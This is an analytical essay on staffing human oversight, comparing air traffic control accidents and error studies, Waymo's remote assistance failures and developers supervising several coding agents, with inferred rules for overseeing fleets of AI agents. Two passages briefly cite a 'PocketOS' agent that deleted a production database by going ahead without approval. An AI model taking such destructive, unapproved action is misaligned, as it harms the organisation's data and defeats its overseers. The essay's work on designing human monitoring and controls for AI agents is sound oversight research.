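Each country or control unit decides whether to adopt the arrangement based on its own needs. According to eATM Portal, the lower workload should bring only marginal gains in capacity. The six countries are evidence that sharing a planner is workable in some real sectors, but they don't show how often the planner falls behind or how much traffic has to rise before a unit goes back to one planner for each executive.

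### When agent overseers could share a planner

The evidence is strongest on tools. A planner for two agent fleets would need software that lists what each agent is about to read or change and flags overlaps between the fleets. The closest equivalent to a what-if function is a trial run on a copy of the data. Because agents are harder to predict than aircraft, these tools will probably miss more conflicts than air traffic tools do. It would be sensible to start with one planner for each executive, record how many real conflicts the software misses and how many false ones it flags, and have two executives share a planner only if both numbers are low.

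The two executives' work should also be related. Sharing a planner saves coordination only where flights cross between the sectors, or where two fleets depend on the same systems. If the fleets had nothing in common, the planner would have to learn two subjects without saving any coordination. At a workshop that CORDIS describes, controllers without extra support found it difficult to plan traffic safely and efficiently in sectors they did not know, because procedures and local geography varied so much. A planner who knows one company database well may also struggle with another.

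Standing agreements would further reduce the planner's work by replacing some case-by-case decisions with rules. For example, any agent might read the customer table at any time, but only one at a time could change its structure. Fleets that do mostly routine work could therefore share a planner more easily than fleets that often need new decisions.

None of these trials tested whether the two executives' load peaks must fall at different times, so that requirement is an inference. Suppose each executive needs the planner for 12 minutes an hour, which puts the planner's utilisation at 40%. If those needs arise independently, both executives will want the planner at once for about 2.4 minutes an hour (20% of 20% of the time). If the same events trigger both, the overlap could be the full 12 minutes, with utilisation still at 40%. Executives' waiting time is therefore a better warning sign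 than the planner's average utilisation.

This condition is in tension with the need for related work. As two fleets depend more on the same database, a shared planner saves more coordination, but a single failure is also more likely to make both executives need the planner at the same time. The bunched flights around Palma cause the same problem, since one airline schedule can load several neighbouring sectors at once.

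### When both executives need the planner at once

Suppose the database that both fleets share starts rejecting changes. The first executive asks whether an agent should finish restructuring a table or undo its changes. The second asks whether the invoicing agents can trust the data they have just read. A planner who knows both fleets can see that the second answer depends on the first. But while the planner works on the first question, the second executive has to plan alone, without knowing what the first fleet has been doing.

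Each executive should be able to pause their own agents without the planner's consent, which gives the planner time to deal with both executives' questions. The planner can then first handle the problem closest to causing permanent damage, even if the other executive asked earlier. Some jobs cannot safely be paused partway, so the planner should avoid scheduling two of them at the same time. If long waits keep recurring, each executive needs their own planner during the hours when they occur.

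## Combining positions when traffic is light

Combining a sector's two positions leaves one person with all the work, because under FAA rules a sector's tasks stay the same whether one, two or three people work it. The FAA applies the same rule, in identical words, to control towers and to the radar units that handle traffic around airports. For an en route sector, it lists 12 responsibilities for the radar controller and 15 for the radar associate. A radar controller who takes over the associate's position is responsible for both lists, but they overlap, so the workload does not double. However, a controller working alone has to choose between talking to a pilot and talking to a neighbouring sector, which two people can do at the same time.

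In light traffic, one controller usually has time to do the work of both positions in turn. The danger is that traffic grows, or something else takes up the controller's time, before a second person returns. Mid-air collisions at Überlingen and Washington show how each can happen.

### Überlingen, July 2002

Late on 1 July 2002, a passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft, and one controller there was working two desks while his colleague took a break.

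This was a habit that nobody had adapted to that night's conditions. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that management at the Swiss provider, Skyguide, had for years tolerated one controller working while the other rested when night traffic was low. According to the Taipei Times (2004), a rule required at least two controllers on duty, but it had become looser in quiet night hours. The FAA's account of the accident, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, also gives low traffic as the reason for having one controller at night.

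Traffic was low, but technicians were carrying out major maintenance at the centre. The radar was running in a fallback mode without its usual on-screen conflict warning, and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were out of use. The controller was also handling a late arrival at Friedrichshafen from his second desk. He gave his first instruction to avoid the collision less than a minute before it happened.

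Controllers at Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre, saw the danger sooner. Their conflict alert went off 2 minutes and 8 seconds before the collision. Twelve seconds later they began calling Zurich. They tried eleven times, hearing first a busy signal and then a ringing tone. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their regulations required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area, and they could not reach him.

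Nobody called the second controller back because the first had not noticed the conflict. Even if Karlsruhe had got through at once, the remaining 1 minute and 56 seconds would have been enough to change one aircraft's level but hardly enough to fetch and brief a colleague. A resting colleague can help when traffic builds up gradually, but only a colleague who is watching can catch a conflict that the working controller has missed.

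The BFU named two immediate causes. Controllers noticed the conflict too late, and the Russian crew followed Zurich's instruction to descend despite their collision avoidance system's advisory to climb. It also named three systemic causes. Management did not ensure that controllers continuously staffed every open workstation at night, it tolerated the practice of one controller resting, and international rules on collision avoidance systems were incomplete and partly contradictory. The BFU did not rank these causes. Skyguide received the widest criticism of any party, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, and accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted three of its managers and the leader of the maintenance project.

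### Washington, January 2025

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The tower normally has a local controller, who handles take-offs and landings, and a helicopter controller, who handles helicopters passing through. That evening one person was doing both jobs, with an assistant.

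The positions had been combined since 3:40 pm, about five hours before the collision. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, could not determine why (*Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, 2026). The supervisor on duty that evening said he had not made the original decision. The tower's procedures once required supervisors to log when they combined or separated the positions, and later also why, but revisions in 2023 and 2024 removed both requirements.

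The procedures still said that the helicopter position should normally be separate from 10 am to 9:30 pm on weekdays. Supervisors could make exceptions after considering seven factors, including weather, staffing and helicopter traffic. On the day of the accident, the positions were separate for only about 1 hour and 20 minutes in total. The supervisor described combining them as "standard". He also recalled that the tower had been handling one helicopter at a time in the hour before the collision. Radar and radio recordings give a different picture:

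| Time before collision | Aircraft on the controller's frequencies | Of which helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| About 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| About 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| About 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

In the last three minutes, the controller's radio transmissions rose from about 4.5 a minute to 7.7. He had told the helicopter crew about the airliner and approved their request to keep clear of it by sight. He meant to warn the airliner's crew too, but other aircraft kept calling and he never did. The assistant, whose duties included watching for conflicts, was writing down what the helicopters were doing. If the positions had been separate, the local controller and assistant would have been handling seven airplanes at the end, and another controller would have been handling the five helicopters.

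The controller felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision and thought about having the positions separated, but then a helicopter left the airspace. He told investigators he would have asked for this if he had received two more helicopters. Traffic then went from 8 aircraft to 12 in about five and a half minutes. By then there was no time to bring someone in, even if he had asked immediately.

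The supervisor could have acted without being asked. Three qualified controllers were on break in the building, so the NTSB ruled out a staff shortage as the reason for combining the positions. It concluded that the supervisor was probably less alert than he should have been, partly because he had been supervising for well over two hours. The agreement that limits controllers to two consecutive hours without a break does not cover supervisors. The tower's procedures gave controllers no guidance on when to ask for relief and supervisors no tool for judging risk beyond the list of factors.

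One of the tower's controllers preferred to combine the positions when there were few helicopters, because it ended the back-and-forth between two people and gave him a fuller picture of the traffic. Other controllers valued the extra pair of eyes and the less crowded radio frequency that came with separate positions. Combining them was therefore reasonable for part of the day, but leaving them combined as the traffic changed was a mistake.

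The NTSB concluded firmly that the positions should have been separate, but said only that the helicopter crew "might" then have received a better warning. In its statement of probable cause, it puts more emphasis on failures in managing the helicopter routes, on the system's overreliance on pilots keeping apart by sight, and on the helicopter crew's failure to do so. It lists the workload of the combined positions among the "additional causal factors", along with the lack of a process for assessing risk as it changed. Combining the positions made it less likely that someone in the tower would notice in time the conflict between the helicopter route and the airliner's approach, but it did not create that conflict.

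### Whether quiet periods are safe

Two accidents cannot show how often combining positions leads to trouble. Rodgers's figures from the 1980s show that controllers also make errors in light traffic, but they don't give the error rate per hour worked.

The NTSB cites an experiment in a simulated control room in which people who had been on task for more than 90 minutes took longer to notice complex events, such as two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. A controller working alone at night may have to detect such a conflict after a long watch, with nobody to take over.

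The FAA stopped scheduling controllers to work alone overnight at 27 airports and other facilities, but later allowed it again in some circumstances, according to the aviation magazine Wings. Budget cuts had meanwhile left the agency unable to check whether its measures against fatigue were working. So there is little basis for calling quiet periods safe, and no reliable figure for how much working alone changes the risk.

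### Errors after a change of controller

Combining and separating positions both require one controller to take over work from another. Researchers have long suspected that these changeovers contribute to errors. Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues reviewed 154 documents from 1960 to 2005 in *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (2006) and found that a relatively high share of errors occurred in a controller's first ten minutes at a position.

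This pattern arises mostly because every controller who signs on works at least some of the first ten minutes, while few are still working after 90. Bailey (2012) corrected for this in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, using records of about 1.4 million sign-ons at six US en route centres in 2006. Controllers at those centres made 290 errors that year, 52 in the first ten minutes and 43 in the next ten. Dividing by the number of controllers still at work gives 3.7 errors per 100,000 in the first ten minutes, 3.4 in the second and 4.3 in the third. The rate reached 5.1 between 60 and 70 minutes, which might reflect fatigue, although Bailey cautioned that the data could not establish this.

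Bailey suggested that about 14 of the 52 early errors might be linked to the changeover, but that estimate uses rates rounded to the nearest whole error per 100,000. The unrounded rates give an excess of only four or five errors over the second ten minutes. Changeovers may still be risky in particular circumstances, but these records do not show a large general danger.

An earlier study, *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008), examined 1,965 errors from June 2001 to June 2004. Investigators had marked the changeover briefing as a cause in 455 of them, but details were available for only 37. Just over half of those 37 occurred in the first ten minutes after the changeover. Nine of these early errors happened because controllers did not use what they had heard in the briefing, and five because the briefing was incomplete. Better checklists would help with incomplete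 briefings, but they cannot make the incoming controller think through the information.

The written accounts of 74 errors mentioned the briefing: 54 involved one controller replacing another, 7 involved combining positions or sectors, and 13 involved splitting them. In one case, two sectors had been combined 31 minutes before the error, and the outgoing controller had not noticed that an aircraft's radar identification was missing from the transfer. Without figures for how often controllers combined or split positions or sectors, the higher count for splitting does not prove that it is more dangerous.

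Controllers made the splitting errors under time pressure, because the workload was already outgrowing what one person could safely handle. Sometimes the working controller had asked for help too late, and sometimes the supervisor had responded slowly or had failed to step in unasked. At Washington's tower, the controller asked too late and the supervisor did not step in unasked. Splitting a position when its controller is already overloaded adds a briefing to that person's work.

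### Rules for combining oversight roles

Nobody appears to have tested rules for combining the executive and planner roles over a fleet of AI agents. Some of the rules below come from air traffic practice, and the others are inferences from the accidents and the error studies. They apply to roles held by people, since there is little reason to switch off a planner program when the fleet is quiet.

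A named supervisor should decide when to combine the roles, and should log the time and the reason. Towers give this decision to a supervisor, and Washington's tower once required both log entries. The person working alone should also be able to bring the second person back without the supervisor's permission. This is an inference from Washington, where separating the positions depended on a controller who hesitated to ask and a supervisor who had not noticed the traffic. The supervisor also needs regular breaks. This is a proposal even in aviation, where the NTSB has recommended time limits for tower supervisors.

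The roles should stay separate during maintenance on the overseers' tools and whenever logs, alerts or the pause control are not working properly. This is inferred from Überlingen, where a habit suited to normal equipment continued while the equipment was degraded. The roles should also stay separate during unusual work, which for agents could mean a first attempt at restructuring a live database, a newly installed model or any job that could permanently delete data. Washington's procedures told supervisors to consider special helicopter operations and the movements of important people, but prohibiting combining during unusual work is an inference.

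To judge whether a fleet is quiet, the supervisor should look at what the agents have permission to change as well as how many approval requests they send. An overseer of the PocketOS agent might have had nothing to approve until the agent deleted the production database. If riskier jobs are planned for the night, the lone overseer can hold them until morning. This is an inference from the FAA's team rule, under which combining positions leaves the same tasks to be done. Starting fewer tasks is therefore the safest way to lighten one person's load.

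Every change in who holds a role should begin with a briefing, as it does in air traffic control. Bailey and colleagues describe the steps the FAA requires. The incoming controller reviews the position, the outgoing controller gives a recorded spoken briefing from a checklist, the incoming controller takes over, and the outgoing controller reviews the position again. The outgoing controller should then watch long enough to see that all is well, though this watch usually lasts less than 30 seconds.

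The suggestions here about what to cover when handing over agents are inferred. The outgoing overseer should explain what each agent is doing, what it may change, which decisions are waiting and what other teams have been promised. If an agent must leave a database column in place because the invoicing team still needs it, the next overseer needs to know that reason as well as the restriction. The incoming overseer should then say what they expect to happen next and what they will do about it. This would show whether they have understood the plan. Not understanding the plan was the more common problem in the first ten minutes after a changeover. The outgoing overseer should also stay longer than 30 seconds if an agent is about to do something irreversible.

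A second person should be within reach whenever one person holds both roles. This recommendation is inferred from both accidents, though air traffic units already keep staff on break in the building. The second person should be able to get to a working console within a set time, and the overseer should test the means of calling them at the start of the shift. The call should not depend on the systems the agents are working on, because a single fault could then disable both the fleet and the means of getting help.

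Neighbouring teams need a way to help too. Karlsruhe's controllers saw the conflict but had no authority to act on it when nobody answered. This suggests that an overseer who sees another team's agent about to damage shared data should be able to pause the agent if that team does not respond at once. Each team should mark in advance any jobs that others must not interrupt.

The roles should be separated while the workload is still well below the point of overload. This is an inference, supported by the late splits that Bailey and colleagues found. The trigger should be based on things software can measure, such as how many agents are waiting for a decision and how long they have waited, because busy people may not notice how busy they have become and asking for help can feel like admitting failure. Overseers should still be free to call for help earlier.

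Separating the roles also takes time, and the trigger has to allow for it. Suppose the second person needs 3 minutes to reach a console, 5 minutes for the briefing and 1 minute to read up on each of 10 agents. They will be ready after 18 minutes, so the call has to go out about that long before the first overseer would become overloaded. Traffic in Washington took less than a third of that time to go from 8 aircraft to 12. For at least 5 of the 18 minutes, the first overseer will be briefing the second person as well as watching the fleet. This calculation is an inference, and an organisation should replace the figures with times from its own drills.

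A sudden launch of new agents may not leave that much time, so when the trigger is reached, the software should hold new tasks until the second person has taken over. The overseer can also pause agents that are safe to pause. Both measures are inferences.

Once separated, the roles should stay separate until the load has been low for some time. The Washington controller was considering asking for help but decided against it when one helicopter left, and within minutes traffic was heavier than before. The waiting period is an inference from that case. It would also reduce the number of briefings on nights when the load keeps rising and falling.

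## Remote staff for driverless taxis

At Waymo, the leading provider of driverless taxis, a car's software sends a request when it needs help, and the next available remote assistant answers. Nobody monitors the cars the way an air traffic controller, even one working alone, monitors every aircraft in a sector. A small staff can therefore support thousands of vehicles, provided that the vehicles need help at different times.

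### Who is on duty

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. The replies from Aurora (2026), Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and others are among the fullest public accounts of this work. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars. Half of the assistants were in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half were in two cities in the Philippines. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), that count includes the Event Response Team, a US-based group that handles collisions and emergencies.

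These figures work out at about 43 cars per person. Trips are a better guide to the load, because some cars are always parked or charging. Waymo provided more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 for every hour that one assistant spent on duty. Neither ratio shows how busy the assistants were. Calculating that requires the number of requests, which Waymo treats as a trade secret.

The fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). There appears to be no newer public figure for staff. If 70 people were still on duty, the ratio would be 64 cars per person, although Waymo said in its letter that requests per mile were falling and that staffing would change accordingly.

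Waymo forecasts demand by city, time of day and expected mileage. Its typical shifts run from 5 am to 2 pm, 1 pm to 10 pm and 9 pm to 6 am, so each overlaps the next by an hour. An assistant who needs a break logs out, and software sends the next request to another assistant. Unlike air traffic controllers, Waymo's assistants have no traffic to hand over at a break. A request typically takes them only seconds.

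### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks with an unusual pattern of cones. The car may send a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. Cars also send requests when their software could proceed confidently but might benefit from more context. The system passes each request to an available assistant certified for that type of question.

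The assistant sees live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D view of what its sensors have detected, and can rewind the recordings. The assistant may answer the car's question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path around an obstacle. Some requests are simpler, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car clean. The assistant cannot steer or brake. The car's software checks each suggestion against current conditions and can delay or reject it, for example if a cyclist is about to cross the proposed path.

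Waymo says an answer arrives within "a matter of seconds" on average. The software keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the question before anyone replies, but sometimes the car stays where it is until it has an answer.

One such request went wrong in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car's software sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

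Waymo describes remote assistance as advice, but in this case the answer worked as permission. The car was correctly stationary until a person's wrong answer set it moving. No second person checked the answer, as a planner controller listening to an executive controller might have done in air traffic control. Waymo reviews a sample of requests and withdraws an assistant's certificate immediately after a mistake, but these measures can only prevent later errors.

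### When a case moves to the emergency team

Requests go to the Event Response Team according to what has happened, regardless of how busy the other assistants are. The team's members, the most experienced assistants, deal with collisions, speak to police and passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road from between two vehicles. She had minor injuries. The car braked to a stop in its lane. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The software had to do the braking because a remote assistant would have been too late even if they had responded within seconds.

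If a car cannot continue, Waymo sends roadside staff to collect it. The Event Response Team also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control. According to Tesla's letter, they can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution during its early deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

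Waymo (2026) later described the evening to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator for passenger services. The city's side is in the SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From about noon | Traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
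| About 3 pm | Waymo starts sending cars back to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless vehicles |

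The cars waited at the intersections for their answers, adding to the congestion. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, nearly two per car. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, staff or tow trucks had to collect the car. Waymo later put the number of these retrievals at 62, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

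Waymo told the regulator that the total includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion or held up by other drivers, as well as those waiting for an assistant. It did not report the length of the queue or the longest wait, so the delay caused by understaffing is unknown. The cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark signals that day. The software could evidently handle most of these intersections, and the trouble came from the minority of crossings where a car waited for a person.

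SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo also blamed the same surge for slow answers on the hotline that police and firefighters use to have a car moved. Emergency dispatchers called that line 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm, spending more than two and a half hours on the phone. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response.

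Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, called the disruption an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). The sequence of events supports his view, since signals had been dark for about five hours before the requests surged, and the company took almost another hour to suspend the service.

### What Waymo changed

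By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a district as without power, so that cars there have more information about why the signals are dark and send fewer requests.

Marking the district probably helps more than adding staff would, because it removes many requests before they reach the queue. It also means cars cross dark intersections with fewer human checks, which is a reasonable tradeoff given the 7,000 successful crossings. But the two changes are specific to traffic signals, and an earthquake or a flood would produce different requests.

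For other emergencies, Waymo relies more on people. At a city hearing in March, its representatives apologised and said the company could bring in more remote assistants when demand rose. KQED reports that they could not say how many it had added. Since July 2026, a California law has also required operators to connect emergency crews with a person within 30 seconds. To meet that limit in a crisis, operators need staff who are kept free from handling the cars' requests.

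Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are. If they have too much to do, whatever the cause, it can call in more people, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of taxis available. Reducing the number of taxis works even when no extra staff are free, though taxis already on the road may still need help. Zoox does not disclose what level of utilisation triggers these steps or how well they have worked.

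### Nobody watches every car

Waymo says its remote assistants do not continuously monitor any car or group of cars. It therefore rejects the comparison some people have made with aircraft dispatchers, the airline staff who follow a flight for its whole journey. The assistants differ from air traffic controllers in the same way.

A planner controller can act before any pilot calls. A remote assistant sees one car's question, answers it and returns to a pool that serves every city. Pooling uses staff efficiently because people who would have little to do in a quiet city can help a busy one. But an assistant answering a question about an unlit traffic light may not know that dozens of colleagues are answering the same question. Waymo's new alert does part of a planner's job by checking for patterns across the fleet that aren't visible in a single request.

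Controllers also notice problems that pilots have not reported. A car sends a request to remote staff only when its software's confidence is low or a rule requires a check. If the software misreads the road with high confidence, there may be no one watching the car.

Waymo's freeway incidents in the autumn of 2026 may be an example. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November in which Waymo cars drove into closed lanes. The company updated its software on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. According to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), California's motor vehicle department then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway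 rides in every market and recalled its whole fleet for a software correction.

In 2024, Waymo had used cones marking a closed lane as its example of when a car requests help. It is unclear whether any of these cars requested it. The regulator complained that the cars failed to recognise the closures properly, and a car that does not detect a closure will not send a request about it. If the cars did not detect the closures, more remote assistants would not have helped, though somebody watching the cars might have noticed the cones.

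### Critics and the companies' replies

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) criticises all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often people help their cars. Waymo replies that the figure would reveal too much to competitors, and that it is a poor measure of performance because cars resolve most requests themselves. This reply is weak on staffing, because a regulator cannot judge whether 70 people are enough without knowing how many requests they receive at the busiest times and how long the cars wait.

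The senator's office also objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, who need a local driving licence but not a US one. It points out that signals between these staff and the cars take a median of 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for US staff. The extra 100 milliseconds matters little when the whole exchange takes seconds and the car still controls its own driving. The wait for a free assistant was a far bigger problem on the night of the power cut. Unfamiliarity with US traffic rules is a more plausible concern, although the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan.

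The bus case weakens every company's claim that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Software can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. It has much less basis for rejecting advice when it has asked a person to interpret the scene because its own reading was uncertain.

Waymo says that its cars are responsible for their own driving whenever they are in autonomous mode. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects to this language because he doubts that a car is really in that mode while it is asking a person for help. Waymo answers that assistants supply information and the software decides what to do with it. It also says that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that its practices met the industry's standard for remote assistance as distinct from remote driving. But a car that waits at an intersection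 for a person's reply still depends on that person.

Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). San Francisco wants regulators to require each company to expand its emergency plans as its fleet grows. The SFMTA argues that the risk to the whole street network rises with the number of vehicles, so a plan adequate for a small fleet may fail for a large one.

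### Planning for agents that all ask at once

A company that runs AI agents could easily repeat Waymo's experience. An average of 43 agents per overseer might work well for months while the agents' problems are unrelated. If the company's login service then fails, every agent that uses it may ask for help within minutes. If 140 of Waymo's 829 cars in San Francisco had asked for help at the same moment, there would have been two requests for every assistant the company had on duty worldwide. The average ratio doesn't show this risk, so a company running AI agents should also count how many agents depend on each shared service. This advice is inferred from the robotaxi cases, and nobody appears to have tested it on a fleet of AI agents.

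Software should group requests that have the same cause so that an overseer can handle them together. If 50 agents report that the login service is down, one instruction to wait could answer them all. A wrong answer would also reach all 50, so the overseer should try any riskier instruction on one agent first. The bus case also suggests that when an agent has stopped because of a possible danger, one person's "no" should not be enough to restart it.

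Each agent also needs a safe way to wait. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no remote assistant responds. The cars in San Francisco waited at intersections and blocked traffic. An agent should finish or undo its current step before it waits, so that it doesn't block other agents. Coding agents that wait for their developer raise a similar problem on a smaller scale.

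People outside the oversight team need their own way to reach it. If an agent is damaging another department's data, that department should not have to wait behind agents' questions. At least one overseer should stay free for such calls during a surge.

The company should also review its approval rules as the fleet grows. A check that takes one person a few seconds a day when there are 10 agents can overwhelm the team when there are 1,000. Removing a check is reasonable if the records show that agents handle the situation correctly without it, as most of the cars did at dark signals. If the company keeps the check, it needs enough staff for the day when every agent needs it at once.

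None of these measures would catch an agent that is wrong and sends no request. To catch such errors, overseers need to spot-check some of the agents that have sent no request, using the logs of the systems those agents work on. Spot checks will miss most of what the agents do, so software-enforced limits remain necessary.

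## One developer supervising several coding agents

A developer who runs several coding agents at once usually oversees them alone. The same person divides the work into tasks, starts the agents, watches their progress, answers their questions and reviews the results. This is like an air traffic sector where one controller works both the planner and executive positions all day, however heavy the traffic gets. Nobody else monitors the developer's workload, and there is no colleague to call back from a break to share it.

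Developers also add to their own workload. *ParallelPilot*, the Microsoft Research paper on coordinating coding agents, reports that developers typically started extra agents to fill the time they would have spent waiting for one to finish. A developer who fills every gap this way has no spare time when something goes wrong, unlike a controller working alone in light traffic.

### How many agents one person handles

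The Microsoft researchers interviewed 14 colleagues who regularly ran agents in parallel, and invited them to share their screens and walk through a real project. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. Their individual peaks ranged from three to eight sessions, although one developer also described sending small, isolated tasks to 20 sessions in the cloud. Another, who ran five or six, was almost always answering agents' questions or redirecting them.

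Three agents is well below the 8 to 12 aircraft one controller typically handles. But a controller does not have to write the flight plans or inspect a flight after it leaves the sector. The developers did the equivalent of both, so their numbers are weak evidence of how many agents an executive could watch with a planner's help.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report a much larger figure in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company that makes the Claude models. They found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study.

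Both ratios divide the total hours run by all agents, including subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of its task), by 40 hours a week for each employee, so they don't measure how many agents a person watches. A ratio of six to one means 240 agent hours per employee per week. That would average six agents running at once if all the hours fell within the working week, or about 1.4 if they were spread over all 168 hours of the week. A developer with three sessions open could reach 240 hours by leaving them running into the night, or sooner if each session used subagents.

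### Waiting for a person

Wilmers and colleagues found that agents spent about 80% of interactive session time waiting for a person. They used employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and hiring scorecards. They also interviewed 17 employees, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report.

At that rate, a developer needs five open sessions to keep an average of one agent working. If the developer is already too busy to answer those five, opening a sixth only lengthens the queue.

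The developer may simply be elsewhere, though. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median Anthropic employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Absence and overload need different remedies. A colleague who can answer routine questions would cover for a developer in a meeting. An overloaded developer is harder to help because the colleague would need a briefing first.

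The 80% figure also depends on how the study treats nights. Suppose an agent works for two hours in the afternoon, asks a question at 6 pm and gets its answer at 9 am. It has waited 15 of 17 hours, or 88% of the session, although nobody was overloaded. According to 박정환, the count of agent hours leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, but it is unclear whether the 80% figure does too. If it does, the waiting comes from short delays during active work and people's attention is scarce, but if it doesn't, much of the waiting may have happened while people slept.

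Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may matter very little for safety. An agent waiting for an answer does no damage as long as it isn't blocking other work, whereas the PocketOS agent did its damage by going ahead. Pressing developers to answer faster might reduce the waiting but produce worse answers.

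Developers need to answer the right request first, but the agents make this difficult. An Anthropic engineer whom Hochstein quotes compared them to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger. Hochstein attributes this to the agents' poor grasp of the engineer's current goals, which leaves them unable to judge when an interruption is worthwhile. In a control sector, the planner does much of the sorting by urgency for the executive, whereas a developer working alone has to open each request to find out how urgent it is.

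### More output than anyone can read

The study also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. It converted the output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups of staff:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
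| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who did nothing but read would get through about 9% of the agents' output, and a second full-time reader would raise that to 19%. Two people reading at random would still miss about four-fifths of it, so a planner could help only by making better choices about what to read.

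The estimate could be off in either direction. A supervisor does not need to read every progress message or abandoned draft, but 250 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose, and code takes longer to read. *ParallelPilot* cites an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, while an agent writes 140 to 200.

Employees at Anthropic have responded by spending more of their effort on managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work". This includes writing reusable instructions, planning and reviewing work for other agents, and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from about 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to 腾讯科技. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%.

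An automatic classifier produced these percentages from 2,000 one-line session summaries, and they measure sessions rather than hours. Even so, much of what it counted is planner's work. That work grew without anyone creating a planner's position, and the people doing it also answered the agents.

### More code to check

Anthropic's engineers were also each making an average of 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as in December 2025, 박정환 reports. To separate the effect of agents from the company's rapid growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. Output rose substantially after adoption, but the engineers chose when to adopt, so those who expected to benefit most may have started first.

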